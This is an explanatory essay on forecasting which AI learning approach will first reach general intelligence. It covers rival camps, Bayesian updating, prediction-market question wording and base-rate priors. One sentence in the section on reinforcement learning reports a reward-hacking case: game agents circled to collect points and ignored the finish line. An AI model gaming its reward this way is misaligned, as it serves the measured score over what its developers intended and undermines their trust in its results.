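# Forecasting which AI learning approach will produce general intelligence

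## The rival learning approaches and the people who back them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at human level or better. No existing system is generally accepted as AGI, but several research camps already claim to know what kind of learning will produce it. A learning approach, or paradigm, is a system's core method of learning and what it learns from. The main candidates are language models trained by prediction and then by reward, agents that learn mostly from the results of their own actions, systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and sensors, and hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules. AGI may also come from an approach nobody has invented yet, a possibility forecasters include as a catch-all hypothesis.

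Forecasting which approach will produce AGI is hard because, unlike weather forecasters, AGI forecasters have no past cases to check their forecasts against. Each camp also tests its systems mostly on tasks that suit them. One uses board games, another uses exams and code, and a third uses robot arms. There is no common scale for comparing a win at Go with a high mark on a coding test.

People also define the goal differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses almost the definition above but does not limit it to cognitive work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speaks of "a country of geniuses in a data center". Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, dislikes the term AGI because he thinks humans are highly specialised and only imagine themselves to be general.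 The definition affects how much a given shortcoming matters. The lack of a robot as nimble as a cat is strong evidence that LeCun's goal has not been reached, but much weaker evidence if the goal is confined to cognitive work.

### How each approach learns

Almost every candidate approach uses a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error or increase a measure of success. The approaches differ in what they measure and where their data come from.

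In pretraining by prediction, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct token. OpenAI's GPT-2 is an early example. In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time of GPT-2, recalled that such a model could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression, although it had not been trained on that exact task.

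In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward instead of a correct answer. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent gathers its own data, whereas in supervised learning people collect and label most of the data, as *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Rewards are easy to get wrong. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and ignored the finish line.

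Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the learner. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) began with the rules of a game and random weights. It played against itself and received a reward based on whether each game ended in a win, loss or draw. Its network learned to predict promising moves and likely winners, and a search program used those predictions to look ahead. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search chose. The opponent improved at the same pace as the learner, so the games never became too easy. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without learning from human games.

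The language-model route trains models first on prediction and then on reward. After pretraining, developers reward the answers that human raters prefer. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a coding task or a proof, a program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Anthropic's Claude models are a current example of this route. Transformer credits verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but most of the knowledge in these models still comes from pretraining on human-made data. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, but new text in a conversation can still change what the model does while that text remains in its input.

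Experience-first learning makes the agent's own actions the main source of data, with little or no human data. AlphaZero is the clearest success so far, though it had exact rules, which the world outside games does not offer. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect superhuman agents that learn "predominantly from experience" in far more open settings. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning. Physics World, reporting on Silver's talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, compares today's AI to a student cramming for an exam and the AI he wants to a baby exploring its surroundings.

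A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change. An agent can use it to try out actions in simulation before committing to one. Some world models generate pictures, such as Google's Genie 3, which turns a text prompt into an interactive scene that an agent can explore for a few minutes. LeCun proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, compresses a piece of video into a representation, a list of numbers that should keep the gist. Another network, the predictor, uses the representation of the visible part to predict the representation of the part that is hidden or still to come. Training measures the error between representations rather than pixels, so the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of leaves behind a passing car. The designers also have to stop the encoder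 from giving every clip the same representation, because the predictor could then always be right without learning anything useful. According to Transformer, a robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of this design from Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

Hybrids, or neurosymbolic systems, join a neural network to a program that handles explicit concepts and rules. Purely symbolic AI was dominant in the 1970s, when researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. A hybrid can use the network for language and perception, and the symbolic part for steps that need strict logic. The start-up Unreasonable Labs sells a hybrid for generating scientific hypotheses, and says that it proposed a layered lattice, like a butterfly's wing, for a sheet that had to be strong,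 flexible and light. The writer and editor at the publication Transformer then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs that looked similar to their untrained eyes, so the example is weak evidence that the symbolic part helps.

These systems differ in breadth as well as in method. A trained system is narrow if it performs one task or a small family of tasks, and general if it performs many unrelated tasks, even badly. AlphaZero's training procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each run produced a separate player for a single game, so a general procedure yielded narrow systems. Claude is a general system. AGI also requires human-level performance across most cognitive work.

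### Who backs which approach, and why

Amodei's case for the language-model route goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic inputs: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. Predicting text is one such objective and pursuing a reward is another. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning now improves as steadily as pretraining did, with scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training time. Other companies have published such curves for maths contests. Amodei says Anthropic finds the same across a wide variety of tasks, but there is only his word for this.

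Paraphrasing Sutton, Patel suggested to Amodei that a system with the true core of human learning would not need a purpose-built practice environment to learn Excel, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised badly, and that generalisation came only when GPT-2 was trained on a broad sweep of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as its tasks spread from maths contests to code and beyond. He grants that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people do not, but guesses that this won't matter, because pretraining may do some of the work that evolution did for the human brain. He gives a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" will arrive within ten years. His technical doubts concern tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars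 or writing a novel.

Amodei also expects models that are good at coding and research to help build their successors, which would favour whichever approach is already ahead. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #193*, Anthropic warns in its revised filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is a warning to investors rather than a measurement, but it bears on which approach produces general intelligence first.

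Sutton draws a different conclusion from the same history. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human knowledge, and Amodei regards his own hypothesis as basically the same idea. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes Sutton and Silver making a similar point, that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge that can come from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". An agent that generates its own data escapes this limit because the data improve as the agent does.

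This view rests on what Sutton and his former student Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a crude approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in, which a model with frozen weights cannot do. They also don't think synthetic data (training data generated by a program) will help, because people must still decide which synthetic data are good. Sutton admires language models as a breakthrough in language, but he estimates that language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

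This may not count against language models as such. Javed notes that Cursor, a coding tool, updates its models' weights using large batches of data from many users. The unsolved problem is learning from a single stream of events, where each naive update damages what the network already knew, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks the solution is to give every weight its own learning rate and to keep adding randomly set units, which ordinary training then tests. Javed believes developers could use these algorithms to train a new foundation model from scratch, and if he is right, the solution might well end up inside a language model. Learning from experience has also required far more practice so far than a person needs. The system that drives Waymo's cars has covered over 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, whereas Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours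 to qualify for a licence test. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left the company Keen to start Oak Lab. The lab aims to build a mind that learns in real time on about 20 watts, but has not yet done so.

LeCun argues that text gives an AI too little to learn from. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* sets out his arithmetic. A large language model trains on some 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or over 100 terabytes in total. A small child has thus received at least as much data as the largest models, all of it about how things move, fall and break. This partly answers Amodei's puzzle, since people hear few words but see a great deal. However, children born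 blind take in far less data and still grow up intelligent, so the volume of visual data alone cannot be what language models are missing.

LeCun's other argument is about planning. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he told a summit in India that an agent must predict the consequences of its actions and that language models cannot do so. He added that generative methods suit language, which is made of discrete symbols, but fail on continuous, noisy data. The claim about consequences, stated that flatly, is hard to reconcile with language-model agents that already finish long computer tasks unaided. Experiments on whether next-token prediction can produce a world model have had mixed results. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it, although it had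 never been shown one. Others trained transformers that gave near-flawless driving directions for New York, but found an internal map full of impossible streets. LeCun's argument is stronger for physical skill. He accepts that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, as Dina (2026) reports from a talk in Paris in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, so he now has a commercial stake in the answer, as Amodei and Sutton do.

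Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of hybrids. He argues mainly that they would be more reliable, because a network that has learned from examples tends to fail on cases unlike them, whereas a rule over symbols applies to every case it covers. Sarma and colleagues place him among the most sceptical of those who expect a new paradigm, as someone who doubts how far deep learning itself can go. Yuan Cao, who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, makes a related point about invention. He compares a language model to a very dense net, which more data can make denser but which always keeps some holes. The comparison is hard to test because it gives no way to tell which discoveries a model would miss.

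### Continuation or plateau

Sarma and colleagues reduce much of this to whether today's deep learning will be enough, given more computing power and data. They consider this arguably the central question in AGI forecasting. Deep learning might fall short because progress stalls, or because progress continues but still stops short of general intelligence. Language models drafted most of their report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

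The "continuation and sufficiency" camp, which includes Amodei, argues that performance has followed regular scaling laws over several orders of magnitude and that no principle determines where this should end. Its members think synthetic data and better training can make up for a shortage of text. They take the breadth of what large models can do as a sign that the models are learning something general, and conclude that AGI needs incremental improvements and tools but no new paradigm.

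The "plateau and insufficiency" camp is less unified. Some expect targeted innovations such as JEPA to close the gap, and others think fluent language is not a sign of understanding. Some argue that current systems cannot even invent the architectures that would work, so people must find them first. The camp also worries about running out of training data, since one estimate is that language models will exhaust the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. It also points to failures on unfamiliar problems and multi-step reasoning, but the study that Sarma and colleagues cite for these failures dates from 2024, several model generations ago.

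Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models perform robustly on problems unlike their training data, on questions of cause and effect, and on long tasks with many steps, that would support the view that scaling is enough to produce general intelligence. Brittleness despite the extra computing power would count against it. The test requires a way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between known examples, and they call the design of such evaluations an unsolved challenge.

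Their question is also narrower than which approach will reach AGI first. They ask whether an approach is sufficient, meaning that it can reach AGI without a new core learning method. A sufficient approach can still come second, and language models could get there first even if Sutton or LeCun is right about which approach is better. According to Transformer, that order is increasingly likely. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees roughly a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

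### Odds, evidence and Bayes' rule

With evidence this patchy, a forecaster needs a rule for how far each piece should move a belief. The starting point is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence in question counts. It is convenient to write it as odds, the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. A 20% chance against an 80% chance gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new, or posterior, odds:

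posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, P(H given E) equals P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). The same formula holds for the rival hypothesis, and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

Someone comes home on a weekday afternoon and wonders whether her flatmate is in. He usually works late, so she gives it a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. She then notices that the kitchen light is on. It is on 90% of the time when he is home and, because he is forgetful, 30% of the time when he is out. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and the posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. This is more than double her initial estimate, but he is still more likely to be out.

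With more than two hypotheses, the forecaster multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. An observation that is equally probable under each hypothesis has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however impressive it is. If the flatmate left the light on every day, she would learn nothing about where he was from seeing it on. In the dispute over sufficiency, another record on a familiar benchmark has a ratio close to 1, because both sides expect such records to continue.

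## Wording the question so that it can be answered

Bayes' rule applies only to hypotheses clear enough to have probabilities, and "which approach will win?" is too vague. A forecaster needs a list of answers, exactly one of which must turn out true, and a future event that will show which one. Two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, have years of practice at writing such questions. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and publishes a combined figure. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. A question "resolves" when someone declares the answer. Many of the figures below come from a handful of people, so the wording of the questions is often more instructive than the numbers.

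### Able, first, and by when

A forecaster could ask whether an approach can reach AGI, whether it will get there first, or whether it will get there first if AGI arrives by 2035. These are separate questions, and their answers can differ widely.

A forecaster can ask whether an approach is sufficient to produce AGI or whether it will be the first to do so. Several approaches may be sufficient, so a forecaster can consistently give language models an 80% chance and experience-first learning a 70% chance. Only one approach can be first, so the chances of being first must add up to 100% across all approaches, assuming AGI arrives at all. An approach that gets there first must be sufficient, so its chance of being first can't exceed its chance of being sufficient.

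Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* is a market on whether large language models (LLMs) are sufficient for AGI. It resolves Yes if there exists an architecture, built or not, that is unambiguously both an LLM and AGI, and that could be trained and run with all the computing power in the world when the market opened. One trader complained that the market "effectively cannot resolve to no". This is nearly true in practice, because a No requires experts to agree that no possible language model would qualify, including untried kinds, while a single working example is enough for a Yes. Another trader suggested setting a transformer's weights so that, run in a loop, it would work through every possible computer program, including AGI. The market's creator then had to add that a system needing 1,000 years to answer a question does not count.

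This market's price rose from 48% in Manifold's December 2024 listing to 74% in June 2025. Its creator warns that the price is a biased guide to the probability. A Yes would probably pay out sooner than a No, which attracts impatient traders to Yes. Traders who expect AGI to kill them have less reason to bet on Yes, because they would have little use for their winnings if language models reached AGI soon.

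The date matters because if AGI arrives early, there will be little time to invent a new method and scale it up. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and is sure it will arrive eventually. She thinks language models have a 70% chance of getting there first if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 40% chance if it arrives later. Her probability that language models get there first and do so by 2035 is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Her probability that they get there first at any date is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%. She could truthfully answer 70%, 35% or 55%, depending on how the question is worded.

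Two Manifold markets differ in how they resolve if AGI doesn't arrive by their deadline. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* resolves as not applicable if there is no AGI by 2049, so its price is a probability given that AGI arrives by then. *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* resolves No if there is no robotic AGI by 2100. Its price of 31% in February 2026 therefore reflects doubts about whether robotic AGI will arrive by then as well as doubts about transformers. If traders thought a robotic AGI by 2100 was 60% likely, a price of 31% would imply about a 52% chance that the first one uses a transformer-like architecture, given that it arrives by 2100.

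### The event that decides it

A question about the first AGI also needs a test for AGI, and the choice of test can change which approach wins. A test that requires a robot favours world models more than a written exam does.

RemNi created *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of a family of Manifold markets, and later left the site, so moderators had to work out what the question meant. They were choosing between an extreme version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and a "drop-in remote worker" definition. The moderator who collected the arguments disclosed a heavy bet on No in these markets. It would have been better to settle the definition and choose a judge with no stake before anyone placed a bet.

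Even a detailed definition may miss what people care about. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026. Its creator worried that a rigid system that can't create new capabilities for itself might still pass Metaculus's test.

A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* defines AGI as a score above 95% on a scale that Hendrycks and colleagues built from ten equally weighted areas of cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. But the scale compares a model with a well-educated adult, so a system could pass the threshold and still be unable to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

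### How narrowly to name the approach

The broadest useful label is "neural network". Deep learning is narrower, since it means neural networks with many layers. The transformer is a narrower category still. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper from Google, introduced this design. Its main component, attention, computes how relevant each token is to every other token and mixes information between them accordingly.

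A narrower description can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Barnett asked a broad version on Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In a copy from October 2024, the median of 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was 84.8%, so some must have given much lower figures. On the narrower question of whether a transformer will be first, Manifold's market stood at 51% at the start of February 2026 and 44% three weeks later. Both figures are below 95%, as logic requires, but the size of the gap means little because the two crowds answered at different times and under different rules.

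The 95% figure is also little help in choosing between the camps. Amodei, Sutton and LeCun all work with deep networks, so the answer would probably be Yes if any of their approaches produced general intelligence.

The categories "language model" and "transformer" overlap, but neither contains the other, since some language models use other designs and some transformers process video. This is one reason why 74% for language models and 44% for transformers are compatible. The other is that the first figure is about whether a suitable system could exist, while the second is about which system comes first.

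Architecture is also different from learning approach. According to *Transformer*, some sceptics blame language models' shortcomings on their structure, and others on their training. The encoder in V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, so a market on transformers might well resolve Yes if LeCun's approach won. A forecaster who had read the market's price as support for the language-model route would then have been misled.

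### Hybrids and the half-attention rule

Attention compares each token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a significant bottleneck. State-space models such as Mamba instead update a fixed-size summary with each token, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. Many developers now combine the two, and *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) reports that such hybrids can balance quality and efficiency well, especially on long texts.

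Manifold's market on the first AGI counts a hybrid model as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by the number of weights in the relevant layers. If public information can't settle that, the market goes by the developers' description of the model. If the AGI consists of several models, the market classifies it by the one that does most of the reasoning and planning.

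This rule is more careful than most, but some real models are still hard to classify. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, notes that AI21's Jamba model has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so it would fail the test if the layers are of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next is harder to classify because it has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. The rule includes "linear attention", a cheaper variant, and excludes recurrence, in which a network updates a stored state token by token. Gated DeltaNet fits both descriptions, so Qwen3-Next could count as all attention or only about a quarter. Dubach also cites a 2024 proof by Gu and Dao that attention and state-space models are two views of the same computation. If so, more information about a model may not settle whether it passes the test.

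Other questions use different criteria. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, a hybrid with transformer parts does not count as a loss for transformers. Under those of Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, a significant fusion of a transformer with other components counts as something new. The same Jamba-like model could therefore help keep the first market at No and push the second towards Yes. Their prices, 15% in April 2026 and 46% in August 2025, are estimates of different events.

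For learning approaches, it makes more sense to look at which part of the system does the reasoning. Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving AGI* allows a language model to have added memory, image models and programs that evaluate its output, as long as it remains the core. An AGI built around a successor to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would not count, even if it used a language model to write its sentences. But "core" is vague too. A trader in the robotic AGI market pointed out that a system made of several transformers and other parts may have no meaningful core. How much each part of such a system contributes is a question for the evidence on general systems.

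### The "Is Attention All You Need?" wager

The best-known bet in this area is between Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Potts (2022) interviewed Rush about the bet in *Podcast episode*. Rush had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to back the idea that a small lab could still come up with something radically new, but he expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky design changes. Chip makers may then build hardware around the transformer, which makes it even harder for a rival to catch up. Rush called the wager a bet on the sociology of science as well as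 on language processing. Because Frankle could win even if a better architecture exists, a win would be only weak evidence that transformers are the best route to AGI.

The proposition also leaves "Transformer-like" undefined. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and that he would have to ask Frankle. (Diffusion models generate output by removing noise step by step.) Traders on Manifold asked about mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. One trader reported Rush's answer that such a model counts if its experts are transformers. Another brought up Jamba, which combines transformer layers with Mamba layers.

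The wager remains open until 1 January 2027. Frankle's side traded at 56% on Manifold in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. If hybrids with some attention count as transformer-like, 98% looks reasonable. Manifold's lower figures make more sense if traders fear a stricter reading, though play money and a thin market may explain part of the gap.

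An older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), was about language modelling in December 2025. In November 2025, the combined forecast from 66 people was 94%.

Confidence is lower for later deadlines. In November 2025, Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* gave 80% for the start of 2027 and 52% for the start of 2030, based on bets from only four traders. The answer counts as yes if the best AI system would be recognisable as an improved version of the language models of 2024.

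### The catch-all hypothesis

In a yes-or-no question, "no" covers every rival approach, including those nobody has thought of yet. A forecast that compares several approaches needs an "other" entry to cover the ones it doesn't name. Someone who listed the candidate architectures in 2016, for example, could not have named the transformer. Without an "other" entry, the probabilities of the named approaches must add up to 100%, so evidence against one raises the probability of the others, even when that evidence suggests that all of them lack something.

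Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* offers four answers. In May 2026, traders gave 7% to transformers simply scaling best, 50% to new breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to another kind of large foundation model, and 38% to a paradigm shift, with JEPA as an example. The second answer could count as either the old approach or a new one, so existing methods have a 7% or a 57% chance depending on how a forecaster classifies it. The last answer combines JEPA, LeCun's well-known design, with unknown approaches, so the 38% doesn't show how much traders expect from either.

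Both problems go away if the forecaster sorts the first AGI with a fixed series of tests and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If rules or programs that people built in do most of the reasoning and planning, the winner is a neurosymbolic hybrid. Tools that a network merely calls on do not count.
2. If the network was pretrained mainly on human-made text, code and pictures and then trained with rewards, the winner is the language-model route.
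3. If its developers started that way but added a new core learning method, such as continual updating of the weights, the winner is an extended language model.
4. If it learned mainly by predicting video or sensor data and uses those predictions to plan, the winner is the world-model approach.
5. If it learned mainly from the results of its own actions, the winner is experience-first learning.
6. Anything else belongs to the catch-all.

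The second test is that the system uses no core learning method that was absent from leading systems on the day the question opened. The order of the answers prevents two from being right at once, and the last answer covers all remaining cases. The question also needs a named panel to apply the tests, because the first company to build a broadly general model may not reveal how, as a trader in the sufficiency market expected. If the panel can't find out within, say, five years, the question should be cancelled.

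A catch-all is easy to abuse because it implies no definite predictions. After any surprise, a forecaster can say that an unknown approach would explain it perfectly. Suppose she gives the language-model route 60%, the other named approaches 20% together and the catch-all 20%. A much larger language model is then hardly better at long tasks than the last one. She thinks this had a 30% chance if the language-model route will win and a 50% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the catch-all rises to 0.10 ÷ 0.38, or about 26%. If she decides afterwards that the disappointment was certain under the catch-all, it rises instead to 0.20 ÷ 0.48, or about 42%.

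Forecasters can prevent this by writing down the likelihoods before the result is known, because the probabilities of success and failure under each hypothesis must add up to one. If failure is certain under the catch-all hypothesis, a success would reduce that hypothesis's probability to zero, and few forecasters would agree to that in advance.

When someone invents a promising new method, it should get its own entry, with a probability taken from the catch-all. If the catch-all is at 20% and the new method seems to have an 8% chance, 12% remains for methods not yet invented. The older approaches lose probability only if there is evidence that the new method will beat them.

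## Starting probabilities before any system is weighed

The forecaster in the last example gave the language-model route 60% and the catch-all 20% before she saw any results. Those figures were only illustrative, and a real forecast needs reasons for its starting probabilities. The reasons should not include the test scores and demonstrations that she will consider later, because she would then count the same evidence twice. That leaves fairly limited evidence: the age of today's methods, the long failure to build AGI, the human brain, the history of AI research and some mathematical theory.

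### The age of the current approach

Lindy's law is the observation that technologies, ideas and other things that don't wear out tend to have more life ahead of them the older they are. A simple version follows from the assumption that today is a random moment in an approach's life. Suppose the approach is a years old and will last T years in total. The fraction of its life that is already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A rival displaces it within the next t years if T is less than a + t, which is the same as a/T being greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), which simplifies to:

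probability of displacement within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

When t equals a, the probability is 50%, so an approach has an even chance of lasting to twice its current age. When t is a third of a, the probability is 25%.

The blogger Scott Alexander used this reasoning in a 2026 post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, against people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. Transformers are nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance is nine years, and there is a 25% chance of one within three. Counting instead from the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI may soon help them.

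These figures depend on which version of the law he uses. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, defines the law as average remaining life being proportional to age. If the average is k times the current age a, the chance of surviving another t years is a/(a + t) raised to the power 1 + 1/k. With k = 1, transformers have nine years left on average, but the median is only 3.7 years because a few very long-lived approaches raise the average. The chance of displacement within three years is 44%. Alexander's version is the limit as k approaches infinity, where the average remaining life is infinite.

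The starting date matters even more. Alexander lists several landmarks on the road to today's language models, and a forecaster could treat any of them as the birth of the current approach. Applying the simple rule to each gives very different answers:

| Current approach, with starting date | Age in 2026 | Time until a 25% chance of displacement | Chance of displacement within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
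| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 56% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 24% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 8% |

These rows are consistent, because a narrow method can be displaced while the broader method that contains it survives. But the language-model approach of training on prediction and then on reward arguably dates from 2022, while the transformers inside the same systems date from 2017. A forecaster could therefore start with 56% or 36% for what looks like the same question. The later landmarks also added to the transformer without replacing it, so "displacement" may be the wrong word for what usually happens.

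The gaps between the last five landmarks are 43, seven, five and two years. Either progress is speeding up or recent advances seem bigger because they are recent. If progress is speeding up, an approach's long survival so far is weak evidence that it will last much longer.

The rule also makes very long futures too probable. The astrophysicist Richard Gott popularised a rule of the same form, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, shows what happens when people apply it without using what they already know about lifespans. Gott's rule gives a man aged 46.3 a one in three chance of living beyond 139. It would give transformers a 10% chance of lasting another 81 years, which is hard to believe in a field this young. For language models, the relevant time scales include how long developers can keep raising their spending and how long the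 supply of text will last.

A successor to the transformer would also take time to develop after it was invented. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander expects the next lag to be shorter, because most of those five years went into scaling up and the data centres now exist. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2036. If the lag is one year, researchers have nine years to invent a successor, and their chance of success under the rule is 50%. If the lag is five years, they have five years and a 36% chance. Even a successor invented in time might not be the method that reaches AGI.

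*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, calls it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects. It may still be possible to estimate how often shifts happen, just as an insurer can price fire risk without knowing which houses will burn down. But that estimate would rest on the six landmarks in Alexander's list, whereas an insurer has thousands of past fires to learn from. Genewein and colleagues also think a shift is likely to come when the current paradigm hits a ceiling, which depends on how well scaling is going rather than on the paradigm's age. Alexander agrees that companies won't gamble on a new paradigm while scaling still works.

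They distinguish paradigm shifts from "evolutions", which are changes that many researchers are already working on, such as continual learning and much longer memory. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is not enough for AGI, and expect some of these evolutions to be necessary. Under the tests in the previous section, a language model that keeps updating its weights counts as an extended language model. That category should get a good share of the prior, but a rule that includes only survival and displacement omits it.

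### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable on that information alone. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that his model is a sequence of Bernoulli trials, each of which either succeeds or fails, with a constant but unknown chance of success.

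He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible chance of success as equally likely at the outset. After 64 failed years, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced it with a more general formula:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

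Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 with v = 1, so after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The chance of failing in that year is 363/364, in the following year 364/365, and so on. The product of these fractions over the 16 years to 2036 simplifies to 363/379, or a 96% chance of failure, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

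The result depends mostly on N, which Davidson had to estimate from loose comparisons with other ambitious technologies. Setting N to 1,000 gives about 1%, and setting it to 100 gives 9%. After he also counted trials by researchers' working years and by computing power, his central estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

The model leaves out how close researchers seem to be to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. After 70 years without AGI, the version with N = 300 gives less than a 3% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and that figure doesn't take the invention of language models into account.

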